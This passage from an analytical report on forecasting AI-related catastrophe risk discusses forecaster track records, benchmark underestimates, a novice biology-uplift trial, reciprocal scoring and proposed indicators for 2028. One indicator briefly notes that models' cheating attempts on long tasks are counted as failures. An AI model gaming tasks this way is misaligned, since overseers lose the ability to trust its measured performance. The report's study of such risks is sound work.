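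A repeat of the trial would provide more evidence, and its results could be compared with those from 2025. Parry and colleagues told their forecasters the 2025 outcome and asked them to predict the results of a repeat with 2026 models. The median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would succeed. In a group of 77, that is about five people, one more than in 2025, so a trial of the same size could hardly confirm or refute that forecast. A success rate of 25% would mean about 19 people, which would be hard to attribute to chance. The forecasters said that if 25% of the AI group and only 5% of the internet group succeeded, their median estimate of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%.

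Even a repeat of the experiment would leave out much of what a terrorist would have to do, because Hong and colleagues gave participants a working laboratory and all the materials. They warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

### What scoring has shown

The best record of ordinary intelligence work comes from Canada. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, compared 1,514 forecasts from intelligence reports with what happened. The analysts' calibration was very good. Their discrimination was also very good, meaning that they gave higher probabilities to events that happened than to events that didn't. Forecasters need both, because someone who says 30% every morning in a place where it rains on 30% of days is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Senior analysts discriminated better than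 junior ones.

The forecasts came from two teams in a unit that covers the Middle East and Africa, according to *Researchers measure accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Yirka, 2014). One forecast, quoted in an article in Policy Options, was that it was "very unlikely [1/10]" that either of two countries would decide to start an offensive war in the next six months. Most six-month periods pass without a new war, so an analyst can do well on questions like that by expecting little to change. *Judging political judgment* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2014) welcomed the study but raised a worry about "apple-orange comparisons" with earlier work in which experts had done badly.

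The study does show that an intelligence agency can measure the accuracy of its own reports. According to Mandel and Irwin's *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (2021), most agencies don't, so they don't know how accurate their reports are.

Forecasts about AI have a shorter and worse record. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 subject experts and superforecasters answered questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%. Across that question and three benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of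 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. The four errors probably amount to one, since all of them came from underestimating how fast language models would improve.

Participants also overestimated at least one outcome. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million.

Both groups in the tournament were far more accurate than educated members of the public, and the median of all their forecasts was more accurate than a typical participant by about one standard deviation. However, individual participants were no more accurate than two simple rules, assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend. The pooled forecasts may have beaten the first rule but not the second.

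The institute's standing panel, which has surveyed experts, superforecasters and the public every month since it began in 2025, has also underestimated AI. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on a hard programming test would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Karger, Murphy and colleagues (2025) found that about half the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

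That miss is less dramatic than it sounds because, as a reader commented, the set had only 15 problems. The model solved five, and the panel had expected about two. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more about one time in 20, and several models had tried, which made it more likely that at least one would do so by chance.

The time-horizon question looks like another underestimate. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest task that any model completed 80% of the time took a person 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters, which implies a doubling about every seven months. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The forecasts were for December, and models have kept improving since May, so only a generous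 marker would call them correct for being close to METR's figure.

Forecasts for 2025 include clearer successes on AI. In one survey, the pooled forecast was about right on benchmarks but too low on companies' revenue and too high on public attention to AI, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found one apparent exception among the benchmarks, Cybench, a cybersecurity test on which the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

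Forecasters have tended to underestimate how well models score in tests, but those who predicted the laboratory trial overestimated what novices would achieve with the models' help. A body that checked only its benchmark forecasts might learn to raise all its estimates, which would make it worse at predicting results like the trial's. It should keep separate records of how accurately it predicts models' test scores and how accurately it predicts what people do with models.

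### Substitutes for an answer

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argues that forecasting tournaments are badly suited to existential risk because feedback is slow and good proxies for distant outcomes are hard to find. An assessment body that can't wait for the outcome has four partial substitutes for it.

A government can ask short-term questions that bear on the long-term one, but it may struggle to find informative ones. In METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that AI development would speed up threefold. The median estimate rose to 20.5% among experts and 18% among superforecasters when they assumed that AI systems had beaten human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. Success at day-long tasks would have given them little new information,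 because many already expected it. The more informative test would take months to run. The worried and unworried forecasters who argued about extinction also struggled to find a useful short-term question. Their best one for 2030 would have closed only about 5% of the gap between them.

Staff can also give forecasters test questions with known answers, as Cooke's method does to set experts' weights. This identifies people who know the subject and are honest about what they don't know. The approach fails when the test questions don't resemble the real one, and nobody has a set of answered questions about AI catastrophes. After Parry and colleagues revealed the trial's result, the 15 people who had predicted it best gave a median of 0.10% for a large outbreak in 2028. The median for everyone who answered again was 0.2%, and there is no way to tell which estimate is closer to the truth.

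Reciprocal scoring is a way to score forecasts without knowing the true answer. Organisers recruit two groups of skilled forecasters who can't communicate, and reward each person for predicting the other group's median. If a forecaster expects the other group to be careful and well informed, her best guess at their median will usually be her best guess at the truth. She therefore has a reason to work hard even on a question whose answer will never be known.

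Reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what others will say, can reward the wrong answer when a forecaster knows something the others don't. If a biologist has private evidence that a risk is 3% but expects the other group to say 0.3%, she scores better by writing 0.3%. In 2022 the method would have rewarded superforecasters for giving AI a tiny chance of winning the mathematical gold medal, because other superforecasters did the same. Predictions of opinion are also easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct *Introducing LEAP*, which announced its standing panel, after critics found an error involving a question that asked people to predict others' views.

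The remaining option is to judge the reasoning rather than the result. A reviewer can check that the conclusion follows from the evidence, that the probabilities add up and that the forecaster considered other explanations. A reviewer doing this would have caught the nine British analysts whose conclusions contradicted their own matrices, but could still miss a false premise behind a sensible argument. Many of the people who underestimated Cybench scores had reasoned that developers would be reluctant to report high ones, because these would suggest dangerous hacking abilities and attract scrutiny. A reviewer might well have preferred that argument to a simple extension of the trend, which would probably have been more accurate.

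### From near questions to catastrophes

Governments that consult proven forecasters about catastrophes assume that skill on near-term questions carries over. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers and colleagues, 2015) found that skill in a geopolitical forecasting tournament was surprisingly consistent over two years and 199 events, so a good record is not just luck. But the assumption also requires that the skill used to forecast ordinary events is the skill that matters for rare disasters.

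Ordinary scoring barely penalizes errors in small probabilities. A forecaster who says 0.1% when the true chance is 1% understates the risk tenfold, yet this worsens her expected Brier score by only about 0.00008. Saying 50% when the true chance is 60% worsens it by more than 100 times as much. Her error is also unlikely to show up quickly in outcomes, because she would have to answer about 300 independent questions with a true chance of 1% to have a 95% chance of seeing even one of the events happen.

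Scoring can also reward forecasters for always expecting little change. Predicting no change did well in the 2022 tournament partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. A forecaster with this habit will have a good record until a disaster occurs, and will fail to predict the disaster.

If skill on the tournament's 38 answered questions carried over strongly to long-term risks, the most accurate forecasters should lean towards one view of those risks. The institute found correlations close to zero between forecasters' accuracy and their risk estimates. Skill may still carry over, because 38 questions measure it only roughly and a rough measure can hide a real correlation. But a minister can't yet use these records to choose between worried and unworried forecasters.

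A good forecasting record is a weak reason to accept an estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several AI systems are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the benchmark's questions, although the comparison relies on human forecasts from 2024. Few ministers would accept such an estimate from one of these systems because of its record. They would want to see its evidence and reasoning first, and they should expect the same from human forecasters.

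A forecaster with a good record is still a better choice than one with no record, because somebody who is careful with arithmetic and past frequencies will make fewer blunders on any question. But being right about elections isn't enough reason to prefer her estimate of 0.1% to another expert's 1%.

### Three indicators for 2028

The 2028 question combines three claims, which are that AI systems will manage very long tasks, that they will have the judgement research requires, and that they will work without human decisions. Staff can write a nearer question for each, with a deadline of 30 November 2027:

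1. Will METR or a government institute report a 50% time horizon of at least 240 hours for any model, counting cheating attempts as failures?
2. Will METR's staff rate as useful at least one in five of the AI-designed tests they are shown, without knowing which tests came from people?
3. Will an outside assessor with access to a developer's records confirm that an AI system completed a research project that would take a skilled person three weeks, with no human decisions after the choice of topic?

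The 240-hour threshold separates two trends that matter for the estimate. The time horizon reported in November 2026 was a working week, or about 40 hours. After a year, it would reach 320 hours if it doubled every four months, but only 160 if it doubled every six. The question about AI-designed tests addresses the dissenters' doubt about research judgement. Newsroom America reported that METR's staff found none of these tests useful in November, and that the models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The third question adds an outside assessor to an indicator that staff already watch, so that a company's own claim can't settle the question.

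A "no" could mean only that nobody made the measurement. METR may lack tasks long enough to measure 240 hours, or may never repeat its exercise in test design, or perhaps no developer will give an assessor access. Staff should record such cases as unresolved, because a "no" would look like a lack of progress.

Three answers of "yes" would not settle the 2028 question either. A three-week project is about 120 hours of work and the team project is about 2,000, or four doublings more. If each doubling takes four months, a first success on the three-week project in late November 2027 would put the team project in March 2029, after the deadline. A first success in June 2027 would put it just before the deadline. The three answers would also be weaker evidence together than they look, because the same improvement in models could easily produce all of them. If the analyst gives each a 40% chance,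 the chance of all three is 6% if they are independent.

The indicators also don't settle how much supervision counts as a human decision in a project that lasts months, or whether faster research would do any harm. Staff should write down beforehand how far each possible result would move their estimate, and ask the dissenters to do the same. Otherwise, if METR reports 200 hours next autumn, both sides could say they expected it.
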